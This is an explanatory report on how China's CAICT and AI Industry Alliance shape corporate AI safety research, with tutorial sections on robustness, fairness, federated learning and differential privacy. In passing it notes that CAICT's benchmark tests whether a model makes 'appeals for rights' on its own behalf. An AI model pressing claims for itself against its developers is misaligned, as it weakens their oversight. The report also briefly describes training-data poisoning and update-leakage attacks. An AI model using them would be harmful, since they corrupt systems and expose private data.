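# How CAICT and China's AI Industry Alliance influence corporate research on trustworthy and safe AI

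## What CAICT and the AI Industry Alliance are

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is a research institute under China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT). It also runs the secretariat of the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), a membership body of several hundred companies, universities and institutes. The two work together on what companies should do to make AI trustworthy and safe, and they have three instruments for it:

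- CAICT publishes papers on the risks of AI and how companies should manage them, among them a 2021 white paper on trustworthy AI.
- It tests companies' models, since April 2024 under a programme called the AI Safety Benchmark, and, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026), it issues certificates and publicises results.
- In December 2024 AIIA published six voluntary AI Safety Commitments, at first with 17 signatory companies, which AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* summarises as promises on safety teams, model testing, data protection, infrastructure, transparency and research.

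None of these has legal force, and observers disagree about how far they steer companies' safety research anyway.

### CAICT

CAICT began as a telecommunications institute. It gives 1957 as its founding year in a profile hosted by GSA, a trade association of mobile suppliers. People in the industry sometimes still use its old name, the Chinese Academy of Telecommunications Research, according to the *Knowledge Base* (2018) of DigiChina, a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy. CAICT is directly under MIIT and is legally a "public institution", a category that also includes state universities and hospitals. It does research and technical work for the ministry but has no power to make rules.

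CAICT helps draft regulations. In its *产品服务导册* (2021), a catalogue of its services, CAICT counts 17 national documents and 112 ministry documents since 2013 for which it led the supporting work on the draft. This is CAICT's own tally, in marketing material, and the topics mentioned alongside it include cheaper broadband and nuisance phone calls, so AI can account for only part of the total. Still, the tally suggests why a company would listen to a CAICT researcher who has no authority over it, since that researcher may be working on the next regulation.

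The catalogue also offers companies technical trials, testing, certification and consulting. CAICT did this kind of work long before large language models. DigiChina describes it as a key technical certifier in China's 5G trials and as one of the outside bodies licensed to take part in security reviews of network products under the Cybersecurity Law. It began third-party evaluations of AI systems in 2018. MLex's *China MIIT think tank plans AI ethics-review center as oversight expands* (2026) reported that CAICT is preparing a service centre to review the ethics of AI systems and advise companies. CAICT is also to host and fund the secretariat of MIIT's own AI standards committee, according to the ministry's plan, *工业和信息化部人工智能标准化技术委员会筹建方案*.

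CAICT's staff numbers and income are poorly documented. DigiChina's profile gives neither, although it credits the institute with an "outsized influence" on the sector. The most important missing figure is the share of income that comes from companies, because an institute that depends on testing and consulting fees has more reason to keep its clients content than one that depends on a ministry budget. The service catalogue suggests that companies pay for some of the work, but doesn't show how much they pay.

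### What the papers are for

CAICT issues white papers, blue papers and research reports, none of which are law. The term "white paper" is looser in China than in Britain, where it means a government's statement of the policy it intends to pursue, often by legislation. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University (CSET, 2023) describes the Chinese AI white papers in its translation series as lengthy research reports from prominent think tanks, most of them with government ties.

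The texts themselves indicate that they are not legally binding. The 2021 white paper, which CAICT wrote with a research lab at the e-commerce company JD, recommends that China draft more legislation on trustworthy AI. The foreword to CAICT's 2024 report on AI risk governance, *人工智能风险治理报告*, invites readers to criticise and correct it. The body of that report lists many steps that organisations "should" take, such as appointing a risk team or red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a system fail or cause harm), but sets no penalty for a company that takes none of them.

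Outside readers treat the papers mainly as a guide to the ministry's thinking. MacroPolo's *Beijing's Approach to Trustworthy AI Isn't So Dissimilar from the World's* (2021) describes CAICT as a think tank that often represents MIIT's position. DigiChina adds that MIIT uses the papers to assert a role for itself in new technologies, at a time when rival parts of the party-state are competing to set standards and strategy. Both readings are plausible and compatible, so a CAICT paper is decent evidence of what MIIT wants, but much weaker evidence of what the Chinese government as a whole has decided.

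### AIIA

AIIA was founded on 13 October 2017, three months after the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its national plan for AI development. *China calls for AI alliance* (Cheng, 2017) reported more than 240 participating companies and institutes, with CAICT among the lead institutes. *What we do to embrace the Intelligence New Norm* (Wang, about early 2018), a set of slides, lists four state bodies as the alliance's supervisors: the National Development and Reform Commission (the economic planning agency), the Ministry of Science and Technology, MIIT, and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates online content.

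A Chinese industry alliance differs from a Western trade association. *China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance* (Luong and Arnold, 2021) explains that a government sponsor typically sets up the alliance, gives it money and policy favours, and supervises its decisions. By 2019, China had 190 such alliances in AI alone.

Luong and Arnold examined AIIA's membership list from March 2020. The alliance claimed 630 members, and the list named 567, including 511 companies, 31 academic institutions and 21 government entities. State-owned enterprises and government members were concentrated in the top of the alliance's three membership tiers. Together they held nearly half of the vice-chair seats, which form the top tier, compared with 19 percent of the middle tier and 9 percent of ordinary memberships. The vice-chairs included China Mobile and the telecoms manufacturer ZTE.

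From this Luong and Arnold conclude that where the priorities of the central government and the industry diverge, AIIA's activities probably reflect the government's more. The inference is reasonable, but it rests largely on who holds the seats, and they note that state-owned enterprises do not follow every order from above. They also found that AIIA passes on state money. iDeepWise, the winner of its 2018 medical AI competition, received 500,000 yuan in cash, 6 million yuan in research subsidies over three years and a 20 million yuan investment from a state-backed fund. Such sums can determine whether a start-up survives, but would make little difference to Alibaba or Tencent, which were also members.

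But they also found that, among the 158 members that worked only on AI, the largest group (45 companies) sold business solutions such as AI-enabled marketing and consulting, which was not among the product categories in the government's action plan. These companies had joined a state-led alliance and kept selling what customers wanted. Readers can also infer little about a company from its AIIA membership. About 70 percent of the corporate members were diversified firms, some with hardly any AI activity, and only around 2 percent of the AI-only firms made general-purpose AI tools. The 2020 membership list predates ChatGPT and the Chinese model developers that followed it, so the mix has probably changed.

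Wang's slides show a general meeting of members, a council, a steering committee, an expert committee and a secretariat, with ten working groups below them. One was a general group, and the others covered policy and regulation, standardisation, academic work and intellectual property, technology and industry, the integration of industry with research and applications, security, evaluation, international cooperation, and popularisation and social responsibility. Security and evaluation were on the agenda from the start, but with modest aims. The evaluation workshops of the first few months covered AI chips, smart speakers and speech services, and, in January 2018, requirements for AI security products.

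### Who runs the alliance

Some English-language accounts treat AIIA as part of CAICT. Others describe it as a consortium under MIIT's guidance, as Singer (2025) does in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a 2024 survey of Chinese institutions that do work similar to the British and American AI safety institutes, describes CAICT as the alliance's manager, which is closer to treating AIIA as part of CAICT.

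Singer is right that AIIA is not formally part of CAICT, but the description is not far off in practice, because CAICT runs AIIA. AIIA is a membership body under ministry guidance, with its own general meeting and council, and MIIT was one of its four original supervisors. CAICT is its secretariat, and CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, is its secretary-general, according to the announcement that accompanied CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025), the successor to the December 2024 commitments. CnAISDA is a network of Chinese institutes that includes CAICT. Wang presented the 2018 slides under both affiliations, with a CAICT email address, and closed with the words "CAICT + AIIA". An MIIT "key laboratory" for AI evaluation, which sits inside CAICT, has its website on AIIA's domain.

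The safety governance committee (安全治理委员会) is an example of CAICT acting through the alliance. CAICT writes in its 2024 risk report that it began to set up the committee in December 2023 *yituo* (依托) AIIA, meaning "relying on" or "by way of" the alliance. CAICT released an "AI risk management system" at the same time. It used the same phrase for the April 2024 launch of the AI Safety Benchmark, which *Chinese AISI Counterparts* describes as a joint product of CAICT and the committee.

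This affects how strong the papers, tests and commitments are as evidence. When a CAICT paper recommends red-teaming, a CAICT test rewards it and an AIIA pledge commits companies to it, the three mostly reflect one institution's view rather than an emerging consensus in Chinese industry. Companies do sign the pledges and submit models for testing, but how much that means depends on what they do afterwards. CAICT wants to help check that too. In the 2025 announcement, it said it would work with the signatories on disclosure and testing to put the promises into practice.

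### The word *anquan*

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) in the committee's name covers both safety (avoiding accidental harm) and security (resisting attack), so translators have to choose one or write both. ChinAI, political scientist Jeffrey Ding's translation newsletter, often uses "safety/security", but its headline on CAICT's 2026 tests has only "Safety". CnAISDA uses "security and safety" in the title of its 2025 framework, but only "Safety" in its English name.

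The choice matters because the work under this heading is varied. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* reports that by August 2024 the AI Safety Benchmark included questions on bias, leaks of personal and corporate data, politically sensitive content, and whether a model makes "appeals for rights" on its own behalf. An English-speaking AI safety researcher would call some of this safety work, some of it data protection, and the political part censorship. The 2025 framework likewise covers encrypting business data and penetration-testing servers as well as red-teaming models.

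If a Chinese company reports that it has doubled its *anquan* team, it may have hired people to filter political content, defend its network, or study how models deceive their users, and the only way to know is to look at what the team does. Translating *anquan* as "AI safety" makes all of this work sound like the study of deception, while "AI security" hides the work on loss of human control that some of these documents contain.

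### Self-discipline

Chinese policy documents use the term "industry self-discipline" (行业自律) for voluntary rules that companies adopt under the guidance of an association or ministry. The English text of CnAISDA's 2025 framework translates it once as "self-regulation" and once as "self-discipline". "Self-discipline" is the better translation, because self-regulation in the Western sense is often an industry's attempt to avoid state intervention, whereas here a ministry's own institute drafts the pledge and invites companies to sign.

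In its 2024 risk report, CAICT says it wants such tools because laws take a long time to write and lag behind the technology. By the time regulators have caught up with language models, developers have moved on to agents and robots. Industry norms, standards and technical tools can change faster, and CAICT describes them as interacting with government regulation, not replacing it. For example, Singer traces China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes back to recommendations and a self-discipline pledge that AIIA working groups, led by CAICT officials, produced in 2019 and 2020. A company that knows this history may well read a new pledge as an early draft of a regulation.

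### MIIT and the CAC

If such a regulation comes, MIIT will probably not lead the drafting. *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, Sheehan's 2026 guide to the Chinese AI bureaucracy, labels the CAC "The Regulator" and MIIT "Tech Support". The CAC has led on the binding rules for recommendation algorithms, deepfakes, generative AI and the labelling of AI-made content, and it enforces them. It is also the office of a Communist Party commission under Cai Qi, Xi Jinping's chief of staff, which gives it direct access to the top leadership. For most of the past five years it has focused on what it calls content security, meaning that AI must not disrupt the state's existing controls on what people read online. In roughly the last two years it has turned to psychological harm, AI-enabled cyberattacks and the risks of AI agents.

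MIIT's job is to promote industrial growth, and it leads on industrial applications of AI. It co-signs the CAC's regulations and supplies much of the technical work behind them, a good deal of it through CAICT. Sheehan cautions that bureaucratic turf wars are hard to read from outside, and the two bodies' roles were never fully separate, since the CAC was one of AIIA's original supervisors. A company can decline CAICT's invitation to have a model tested, but it must complete the registration and testing that the CAC requires before a public chatbot goes online.

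## Competing accounts of their influence on company research

CAICT and AIIA steer a company's research when they cause a change in what it studies, tests, staffs or publishes that would not otherwise have happened. It is hard to establish what the company would have done without them. A company that signs an AIIA pledge to red-team its models, and then does so, might have run the same tests without the pledge because the CAC requires testing before launch, because a bank wanted evidence before buying, or because its engineers had read how OpenAI does it.

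Steering in this sense need not be large or useful. If a company retrains its chatbot to stop asking for rights because the AI Safety Benchmark has questions about that, CAICT has steered the company's research. A company that writes up old work at CAICT's request has changed what it publishes but not what it studies. CAICT can also steer research through the state. If one of its proposals ends up in a binding rule, CAICT is partly responsible for the work companies do to comply. But if CAICT and the CAC both react to the same wave of deepfake fraud, CAICT hasn't caused the CAC's rule just by publishing first.

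Nobody can observe what a company would have done without CAICT's influence, so evidence of that influence is always indirect. It would be good evidence if a company changed its practice on a point specific to a CAICT test soon after the test, while companies outside the programme did not. Agreement between CAICT's papers and company practice is weak evidence, because it would be just as likely if CAICT had copied the companies.

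### Shared tools where law is too slow

In its December 2024 risk report, CAICT gives three reasons why industry should take a larger part in governing AI:

- **Speed.** The public expects a prompt response to new problems, and industry can revise its norms and tools faster than lawmakers can revise a law.
- **Borders.** A national regulator's authority stops at the border, but a flaw in a popular open model can spread to many countries. CAICT thinks governments can write rules for open models easily enough but will struggle to enforce them. Industry bodies can run joint tests with foreign counterparts, make their tools compatible and join semi-official dialogues.
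- **Supply chains.** Data, models, software, computing infrastructure and applications often come from different companies. CAICT cites a 2023 Brookings Institution report on "downstream" developers, who modify a model that someone else trained and build it into another product, so that neither side understands the whole system. CAICT wants a shared framework to get these companies exchanging information.

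CAICT calls companies the "core subject" of risk governance because they hold most of the resources needed for it. It says companies urgently need a practical scheme for finding, assessing and handling risks. It describes industry bodies as a bridge that brings engineering experience to lawmakers and helps companies apply policy.

A recent pact on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) fits this account well. CAICT had written in its 2024 report that governance of agents was falling behind. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026) reported that 20 founding organisations, led by CAICT and including Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi, released a self-discipline convention on agents in November 2026. Its eight measures include security defences and user protection, but also interoperability between companies'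 systems and faster deployment in industry.

All three reasons are sensible, but they explain why industry *should* have shared tools, and companies could agree with them without changing what they do. CAICT also sells testing and consulting, so it has a financial interest in the conclusion. The point about borders is a better argument for cooperation between Chinese and foreign companies than for a pledge among Chinese ones. CAICT does some work of that kind. In May 2024 it helped launch an international effort on standards for watermarking AI-generated media, with partners including the International Telecommunication Union, Adobe and Microsoft.

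### Early notice of state policy

Singer sees CAICT's voluntary texts as forerunners of state policy. Chinese companies have more explicit ties to government than Western ones, and industry initiatives in China usually follow government priorities. MIIT's backing therefore gives a pledge weight that a similar promise in California would lack. The alliance's work in 2019 and 2020 contributed to later regulation, and a company that expects this to happen again has a reason to start acting on a voluntary text before it becomes binding.

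*Chinese AISI Counterparts* similarly judges that CAICT "likely has a high degree of influence" over the Chinese AI industry because it leads AIIA. The survey infers this influence from CAICT's position and does not trace it to a decision at any particular company.

Sheehan (2022), in *China's New AI Governance Initiatives Shouldn't Be Ignored*, suggested a more specific way CAICT could direct research. The CAC wanted companies to be able to explain their recommendation algorithms, but the science of doing so was immature. Sheehan expected the tools or certificates that define "explainable" to come from CAICT. Because CAICT would then decide what satisfies the regulator, companies would have a reason to research whatever its certificates measure. Sheehan had made a more hopeful version of this argument a year earlier, in a MacroPolo article on the trustworthy AI white paper. It argued that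 public benchmarks such as ImageNet, an image-recognition contest, had driven progress in their fields, and that benchmarks for robustness or explainability might do the same.

In 2022 he was more guarded. He thought certification could speed up research on how algorithms reach their outputs, or could turn into "bureaucratic rent seeking", in which an institution profits from being a gatekeeper without improving anything. He expected the outcome to depend on how rigorous the tests were.

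The forerunner account has two weak points. First, the CAC, not MIIT, leads on binding rules. Sheehan already saw it as having the upper hand in 2022, when MIIT's leadership had not yet issued its own policy document on trustworthy AI. A CAICT text is therefore a good forecast of binding rules only where the CAC takes up the idea. Second, the account relies on a single successful precedent. Judging how seriously a company should take the next pledge would also require counting the CAICT proposals that never became rules, which Singer does not attempt.

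### Foreign practice in Chinese form

Singer also thinks that CAICT adapts foreign practice for Chinese use, and that the Seoul Commitments probably inspired the December 2024 commitments. He sees this as part of a wider pattern in which China launches a domestic project in "Party-speak" shortly before joining an international one. For example, it announced its Global AI Governance Initiative about two weeks before signing the Bletchley Declaration, the statement on AI risk from the UK's November 2023 summit. Singer thinks China does this because a governance idea needs recognisably Chinese roots to keep its legitimacy there.

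Elmgren, Singer and Guest (2025) write in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* that Chinese developers and researchers more widely have begun adapting measures pioneered abroad. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) had traced this process in more detail a few months earlier in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, drawing on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language media reports and party documents. They follow the idea of catastrophic AI risk from a small group of Chinese scientists in the late 2010s, through joint statements with Western scientists in 2023 and the Bletchley summit, to the founding of CnAISDA. They conclude that safety ideas can spread between political systems without a treaty. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, likewise writes that China's AI policy community has no trouble learning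 from American policy ideas. He adds that technical research on frontier safety is newer in China, so Chinese researchers have plenty to learn from work done elsewhere.

This borrowing probably happens, but companies may not need CAICT for it. Their engineers can read Anthropic's or Google DeepMind's safety policies directly. Other Chinese institutions also import ideas. Elmgren and colleagues report that Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed research institute, published a frontier risk framework with the consultancy Concordia AI in 2025 and used testing software from the UK's AI Security Institute. CAICT influences company research through borrowing only if a company would have ignored the foreign version or if CAICT changed the content. What CAICT adds to foreign texts or leaves out therefore deserves more attention than the similarities.

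### Many texts, little action on severe risks

The researchers who describe the borrowing also doubt that it has achieved much. Elmgren and colleagues write that CnAISDA, like the Chinese AI safety ecosystem more broadly, has taken "little substantive action" on potentially global risks. In their view, Chinese policy treats frontier safety as secondary to economic growth. Their earlier paper found that China's engagement abroad had yet to produce substantive safety policy at home, especially on rigorous testing of Chinese frontier models. Singer and colleagues note that the quality of evaluations by CAICT and other CnAISDA members is sometimes unclear, and suspect that the government backed CnAISDA mainly to take part in international discussions.

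AIIA's Deep Alignment project is a small example of written plans without visible results. AIIA announced it in October 2023, with CAICT's involvement, and promised a practical guide, databases and tools for aligning general-purpose AI with human values. A year later, *Chinese AISI Counterparts* had found no outputs from it. Outputs may still exist, since companies can do safety work without publishing it, but a guide meant for the industry ought to be easy to find.

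Elmgren and colleagues' claim that CAICT has limited effect concerns only severe risks. It would still hold if CAICT had a large effect on how companies handle bias, data leaks or political content. Elmgren and Guest also wrote *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, which gives a high estimate of CAICT's influence. The two positions are consistent if CAICT has influence over the industry but uses little of it to address weapons or loss of control.

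The October 2025 article treats DeepSeek's absence from the second round of commitments as a bad sign. A reader commenting under it calls the article "highly misleading", arguing that the second text was only a plan for future work and that DeepSeek and others had just disclosed how they carried out the original promises. If so, the missing signature is weak evidence, and the matter has to be judged from the companies' disclosures.

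### Companies lead and CAICT records

The influence may instead run mostly from large companies to CAICT, with the companies deciding what safety work to do and CAICT writing it down. This hypothesis has no prominent defender, but it is worth considering because the companies have the models, the computing power and most of the engineers.

Several facts suggest how companies could influence CAICT and AIIA. Luong and Arnold quote AIIA's official description, "driven by the market and dominated by companies", and its working groups gather members' input for white papers. Sheehan (2026) writes that experts from industry, academia and government draft China's technical standards for AI together. CAICT says that its 2024 report draws on industry practice, and the report describes tools that companies had already built, such as Alibaba's CValues test set and SenseTime's SenseTrust governance platform.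 If CAICT then recommends a practice that Alibaba already follows, Alibaba's later compliance is not evidence that CAICT steered the company.

Luong and Arnold reject the official description and conclude that the state dominates AIIA. They cite the distribution of seats and the alliance's argument that authoritative third parties such as itself, rather than private companies, should lead the development of AI chip standards. This is evidence against the hypothesis, but it concerns industrial policy before ChatGPT. CAICT probably depends more on companies' knowledge when working out how to test large language models.

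Even if the hypothesis is right, CAICT could still influence smaller developers by turning one company's practice into a checklist, which they may adopt to win a certificate. This might change a good deal at a start-up with no safety team, even if CAICT had changed little at Alibaba.

### Which accounts can be true together

Most of these accounts can be combined. Singer combines two, arguing that the content of a pledge comes from abroad and its force comes from MIIT. Elmgren and colleagues also combine two, as they think that China has imported foreign practice and that little has since been done about severe risks.

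In March 2024 CAICT and Concordia AI asked for examples of good practice in managing frontier risk. According to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, the call covered model evaluations, red-teaming and "responsible extension plans", which apparently refers to the policies in which Anthropic and other Western developers tie safeguards to a model's capabilities. This one exercise can fit three accounts, because the categories look foreign, the examples were to come from practitioners, and the purpose was to build shared tools.

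CAICT's own account is in some tension with the view that pledges are forerunners of regulation. CAICT wants industry rules to be flexible and also to inform law. But a company that reads a pledge as a draft regulation will hesitate to promise anything expensive, so pledges could become vaguer if they carry the weight that Singer describes.

The accounts conflict more sharply over cause and effect. If companies prepare early for whatever MIIT backs, CAICT's texts on severe risks should lead to some work on those risks, but according to the limited-effect account, they mostly haven't. If the largest companies set the agenda, CAICT cannot be steering them on the same points, even if it steers other companies.

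### Four questions that divide the accounts

Dates and wording can help show who sets the agenda. If a practice appears in a foreign policy, then in a CAICT text and only then at Chinese companies, the order suggests that CAICT adapted it from abroad. If a large Chinese company had the practice before CAICT did, the company probably led.

Developers of leading models have little reason to do new research in response to a test their models already pass, and more reason if their models fail it and improving could earn them a certificate or publicity.

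Evidence that a company has acted must go beyond a signature to new studies, tests, staff or publications, especially those that came after CAICT's involvement and that the CAC did not already require.

Shared wording between a CAICT text and a later state rule is better evidence that the state follows CAICT than a shared topic is. CAICT proposals that never became rules are also relevant evidence.

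The holders of these accounts state only some of the predictions below, and the rest follow from their reasoning.

| Account | Who writes the agenda? | What do the tests reward? | Do companies act? | Does the state follow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared tools (CAICT) | CAICT and companies together, with frequent revisions | Practical risk management that other companies can copy | Yes, because shared tools make action easier | In part, with law and industry rules informing each other |
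| Forerunner of policy (Singer) | CAICT, in line with MIIT's priorities | What regulators are likely to require next | Yes, before the law obliges them | Yes, often with recognisable content |
| Adapter of foreign practice (Singer; Elmgren and colleagues) | Foreign developers and summits, with CAICT as editor | Foreign safety practices, adjusted to Chinese priorities | Yes, mainly where the practice is already common abroad | Sometimes, once a Chinese version exists |
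| Limited effect (Elmgren and colleagues) | CAICT may write it, but the text changes little on severe risks | Everyday harms and political content more than severe risks | They sign and report, but do little new on severe risks | Rarely on severe risks, while growth comes first |
| Companies lead (hypothesis) | The largest companies | What leading models already do well | The leaders already did; smaller companies may copy them | Mostly where large companies accept the cost |

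## The 2021 white paper on trustworthy AI

CAICT wrote China's first high-profile white paper on trustworthy AI with JD Explore Academy, a laboratory of the online retailer JD, so the paper is a good case for asking who writes CAICT's agenda. The *White Paper on Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2021) came out on 9 July 2021, according to CSET's *Translation Snapshot Chinese AI White Papers*. *More responsible, trustworthy technology called for* (He, 2021) reported its release at that month's World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai.

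### What the paper argues

The preface begins with Xi Jinping, who told a Politburo study session in October 2018 that China must ensure AI is secure, reliable and controllable. It then cites the G20, which adopted principles for trustworthy AI in June 2019, and the European Union and the United States, which had put user trust at the centre of their own AI ethics. CAICT and JD Explore Academy argue that since governments already agree on the principles, turning them into technologies, products and applications is now an urgent task for industry.

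The 2021 white paper defines trustworthy AI by five properties: reliability and controllability, transparency and explainability, data protection, clear responsibility, and diversity and inclusiveness. These properties address specific risks, and those that He quotes from the paper include insecure algorithms, opaque models and biased decisions that come from the data. The preface identifies stability, explainability and fairness as the issues that concern everyone most.

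Little of this was new in 2021. MacroPolo found that the five properties match a 2020 framework from the consulting firm Deloitte almost exactly and are close to the OECD's definition. One section of the white paper reviews foreign initiatives, from White House executive orders to projects at IBM and the Linux Foundation. The word "controllable" is probably the most Chinese part of the list, since it repeats Xi's phrase from 2018.

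The white paper recommends that companies build these properties into their products and make more use of certain privacy methods, and that the government draft more legislation. It also gives testing bodies a large role because it treats testing and evaluation as a key part of making AI trustworthy. CAICT had already launched its first official "Trustworthy AI Evaluation" in April 2021, three months before the paper came out, and called on companies to submit products.

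The OECD's register of national AI policies lists MIIT as the organisation responsible for the white paper (OECD, *White Paper on Trustworthy AI*, 2025). A "national contact point" supplied the entry, so the Chinese government apparently regards the paper as the ministry's, even though a retailer co-wrote it.

### The research behind the properties

Achieving each property requires research, which *Trustworthy AI* (Li, Qi and colleagues, 2021) surveys in detail. All eight authors were at JD, and the survey appeared in October 2021, three months after the white paper.

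Reliability depends on robustness, the ability to cope with faulty, unfamiliar or hostile input. Someone wearing glasses with a printed pattern can fool a face-recognition system, and an attacker who secretly adds prepared examples to the training data can change how a model responds to certain patterns. The usual defence against hostile inputs is adversarial training, in which developers generate inputs that fool the model, add them to the training data with the correct labels, and retrain it.

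To measure robustness, researchers look for the smallest change to an input that flips the model's answer. If an attack succeeds with a change of size 0.03 and a proof shows that no change below 0.01 can succeed, the smallest change for that input is between 0.01 and 0.03. Only the proof gives a guarantee, and the exact calculation is intractable for large networks, so researchers use approximations. Li and colleagues acknowledge that conventional adversarial training protects against the attacks used in training but leaves the model open to others, that attackers later beat an improved version, and that the method tends to lower accuracy. Making a system controllable is more a matter of engineering, such as letting a human step in or having a self-driving car stop when its software fails.

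To make a system explainable, developers can choose a model simple enough to read, such as a small decision tree, but simple models do badly at tasks like recognising images. Researchers therefore also try to explain complex models after the fact. LIME, a widely used method, fits a simple linear model to the complex model's behaviour around a single case. It might show a rejected loan applicant that income counted most against the application. A "counterfactual" explanation would describe a change that would have led to approval. Such explanations can shift when the input barely changes, and it is hard to tell whether they reflect what the model computed.

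Transparency is more about documenting what the system is for, where its data came from and how well it performs. It can conflict with other properties, since publishing too much about data and algorithms may expose private information or help an attacker.

Clear responsibility depends more on record-keeping than on new algorithms. Engineers have proposed event recorders for self-driving cars, modelled on flight recorders, and tamper-proof logs of where training data came from, which auditors then check. Li and colleagues think internal auditors can cover a system's whole life without leaking trade secrets, while independent outsiders do more to win public trust. CAICT sells outside testing, so the property of clear responsibility creates demand for its services as well as for research.

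Inclusiveness depends on fairness testing, but standards of fairness can conflict, and no algorithm can choose between them. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a warehouse job that requires heavy lifting, and 60 of the men and 30 of the women can do it. An employer who hires exactly those 90 people treats equally able candidates equally, a standard that researchers call separation. But hiring 60 percent of the men and 30 percent of the women violates independence, the standard that both groups should have the same hiring rate. To hire 45 men and 45 women instead, the employer would have to reject 15 men who can do the job and hire 15 women who can't.

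Developers can move a model towards either standard by giving some training examples more weight, adding a penalty for unfairness during training, or adjusting the model's outputs afterwards. Someone has to choose the standard first, and if CAICT writes the fairness test that companies want to pass, CAICT makes that choice.

### Federated learning

For data protection, the white paper recommends two methods by name, federated learning and differential privacy. In CSET's summary, CAICT and JD Explore Academy recommend them to help AI systems withstand cyberattacks. Both are mainly privacy methods, although Li and colleagues also cite work that uses differential privacy to harden models against hostile inputs.

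Federated learning lets several organisations train one model without pooling their data. JD Retail Technology's *Federated Learning and the 9NFL Platform* credits Google with first proposing it in 2016. Hospitals are the standard example, because each has records only for local patients, often too few to train a good model, and cannot simply hand them over. The training goes like this:

1. A central server sends every hospital a copy of the current model.
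2. Each hospital trains its copy for a short time on its own patients.
3. Each hospital sends back the changed parameters (the numbers that define the model) and keeps the patient records.
4. The server averages the parameters, usually giving more weight to hospitals with more patients.
5. The server sends out the averaged model, and the hospitals repeat the process until the model stops improving.

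Suppose two hospitals train a shared model without sending their patient records to the server, and one of the model's parameters starts at 0.50. Training moves the parameter to 0.70 at a hospital with 1,000 patients and to 0.54 at a hospital with 3,000. The server averages the two values, weighted by number of patients, and sets the parameter to (1,000 × 0.70 + 3,000 × 0.54) / 4,000 = 0.58.

This version, called horizontal federated learning, suits organisations that hold the same kind of information about different people. A retailer and a bank may share many customers, but the retailer knows what they buy and the bank knows whether they repay their debts. In vertical federated learning, the two first match their common customers. Each then does its part of the calculation on its own data and exchanges intermediate results, often using homomorphic encryption, which allows arithmetic on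 numbers that stay encrypted.

Parameter updates can reveal an organisation's records even when the records themselves stay in-house. An attack called "deep leakage" can reconstruct training images from such updates. Li and colleagues mention the attack in an appendix on face recognition and offer federated learning as a solution, which is odd because federated learning sends out the kind of updates the attack exploits. The organisations need extra protection, such as encrypting the updates so that the server can read only the total, or adding random noise. *Belt and Braces*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, covers the second approach, which combines federated learning with differential privacy.

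### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a limit on how much a published result can reveal about any one person. Take two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except for one person's record. Let M be a procedure that computes something from a dataset and uses some randomness. M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets and every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

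Changing one person's record can therefore make a result at most e^ε times as likely. If ε is 0, the probabilities are the same whatever the record contains, so the result carries no information about anyone. A larger ε allows more accurate results but gives less privacy.

The easiest example of this is randomised response, an old survey technique. Suppose a lender wants to know how many of its 10,000 customers have an undeclared debt. Each customer tosses a coin in private. If it lands heads, the customer answers truthfully. If it lands tails, the customer tosses again and says "yes" for heads and "no" for tails, whatever the truth is.

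A customer with a hidden debt says "yes" with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4. A customer without one says "yes" only after tails and then heads, which has probability 1/4. The first probability is three times the second, and the two are swapped for "no". So e^ε = 3, and ε is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1.

The lender can still estimate the share of customers with a hidden debt. If the true share is p, the expected share of "yes" answers is 1/4 + p/2. Suppose 3,500 of the 10,000 customers say "yes". Then 0.35 = 0.25 + p/2, which gives p = 0.20, or about 2,000 customers. The standard error is about 1 percentage point. If everyone had told the truth without using the coins, it would have been 0.4 points, so the lender would need nearly six times as many customers to get the same precision with the coins.

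The lender learns much less about any individual. Before the survey, it would have estimated a 20 percent chance that a given customer has a hidden debt. After that customer answers "yes", it should raise the estimate to 0.20 × 0.75 / 0.35, or about 43 percent. The odds have tripled from 1:4 to 3:4, the most that ε = ln 3 permits, and the customer can still plausibly attribute the answer to the coin.

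Repetition weakens the protection. If the lender asks the same question ten times and the customer tosses fresh coins each time, the values of ε add up to about 11, and the limit on the ratio rises from 3 to 3^10, or 59,049. Readers therefore need to know the total ε to judge how well a product that uses differential privacy protects its users.

Companies use such methods. Li and colleagues cite Apple, which transforms user data so that nobody can recover the original, and RAPPOR, an algorithm that builds on randomised response to collect statistics about users' software. To train a neural network with differential privacy, developers limit how far any single example can move the parameters and then add random noise to the combined update. The model is then unlikely to memorise one customer's details. This matters for language models because Li and colleagues report that some have reproduced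 private information from their training text, such as addresses.

The guarantee holds whatever else an attacker knows about the person and whatever the attacker does with the result. But it covers only how one person's record affects the output. If a study shows that people who buy cigarettes have higher medical bills, an insurer can still draw conclusions about a smoker who never took part. The guarantee also does not protect what users later type into the finished product.

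It can also work against fairness, because the same noise that hardly matters for the majority can make the figures for a small group useless. In the lender's survey, the estimate has a standard error of about 1 point for all 10,000 customers, but almost 10 points for a minority group of 100.

The guarantee does not cover harmful outputs. A program that ignores its data and prints the same racist insult every time satisfies the inequality with ε = 0, which is perfect privacy. A chatbot trained with differential privacy can also explain how to build a bomb, because the inequality only compares it with a chatbot trained on almost the same data, which may give the same explanation.

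The OECD's *Sharing trustworthy AI models with privacy-enhancing technologies* (2025) recommends differential privacy, among other tools, for organisations that want to build or share models confidentially. But it also says these technologies are "not silver bullets" and that usefulness, efficiency and ease of use remain hard to balance, even when organisations combine several of the technologies. A company could therefore follow the white paper's privacy advice fully, and do excellent research in the process, without learning anything about whether its models are dangerous.

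### Law, insurance and artificial general intelligence

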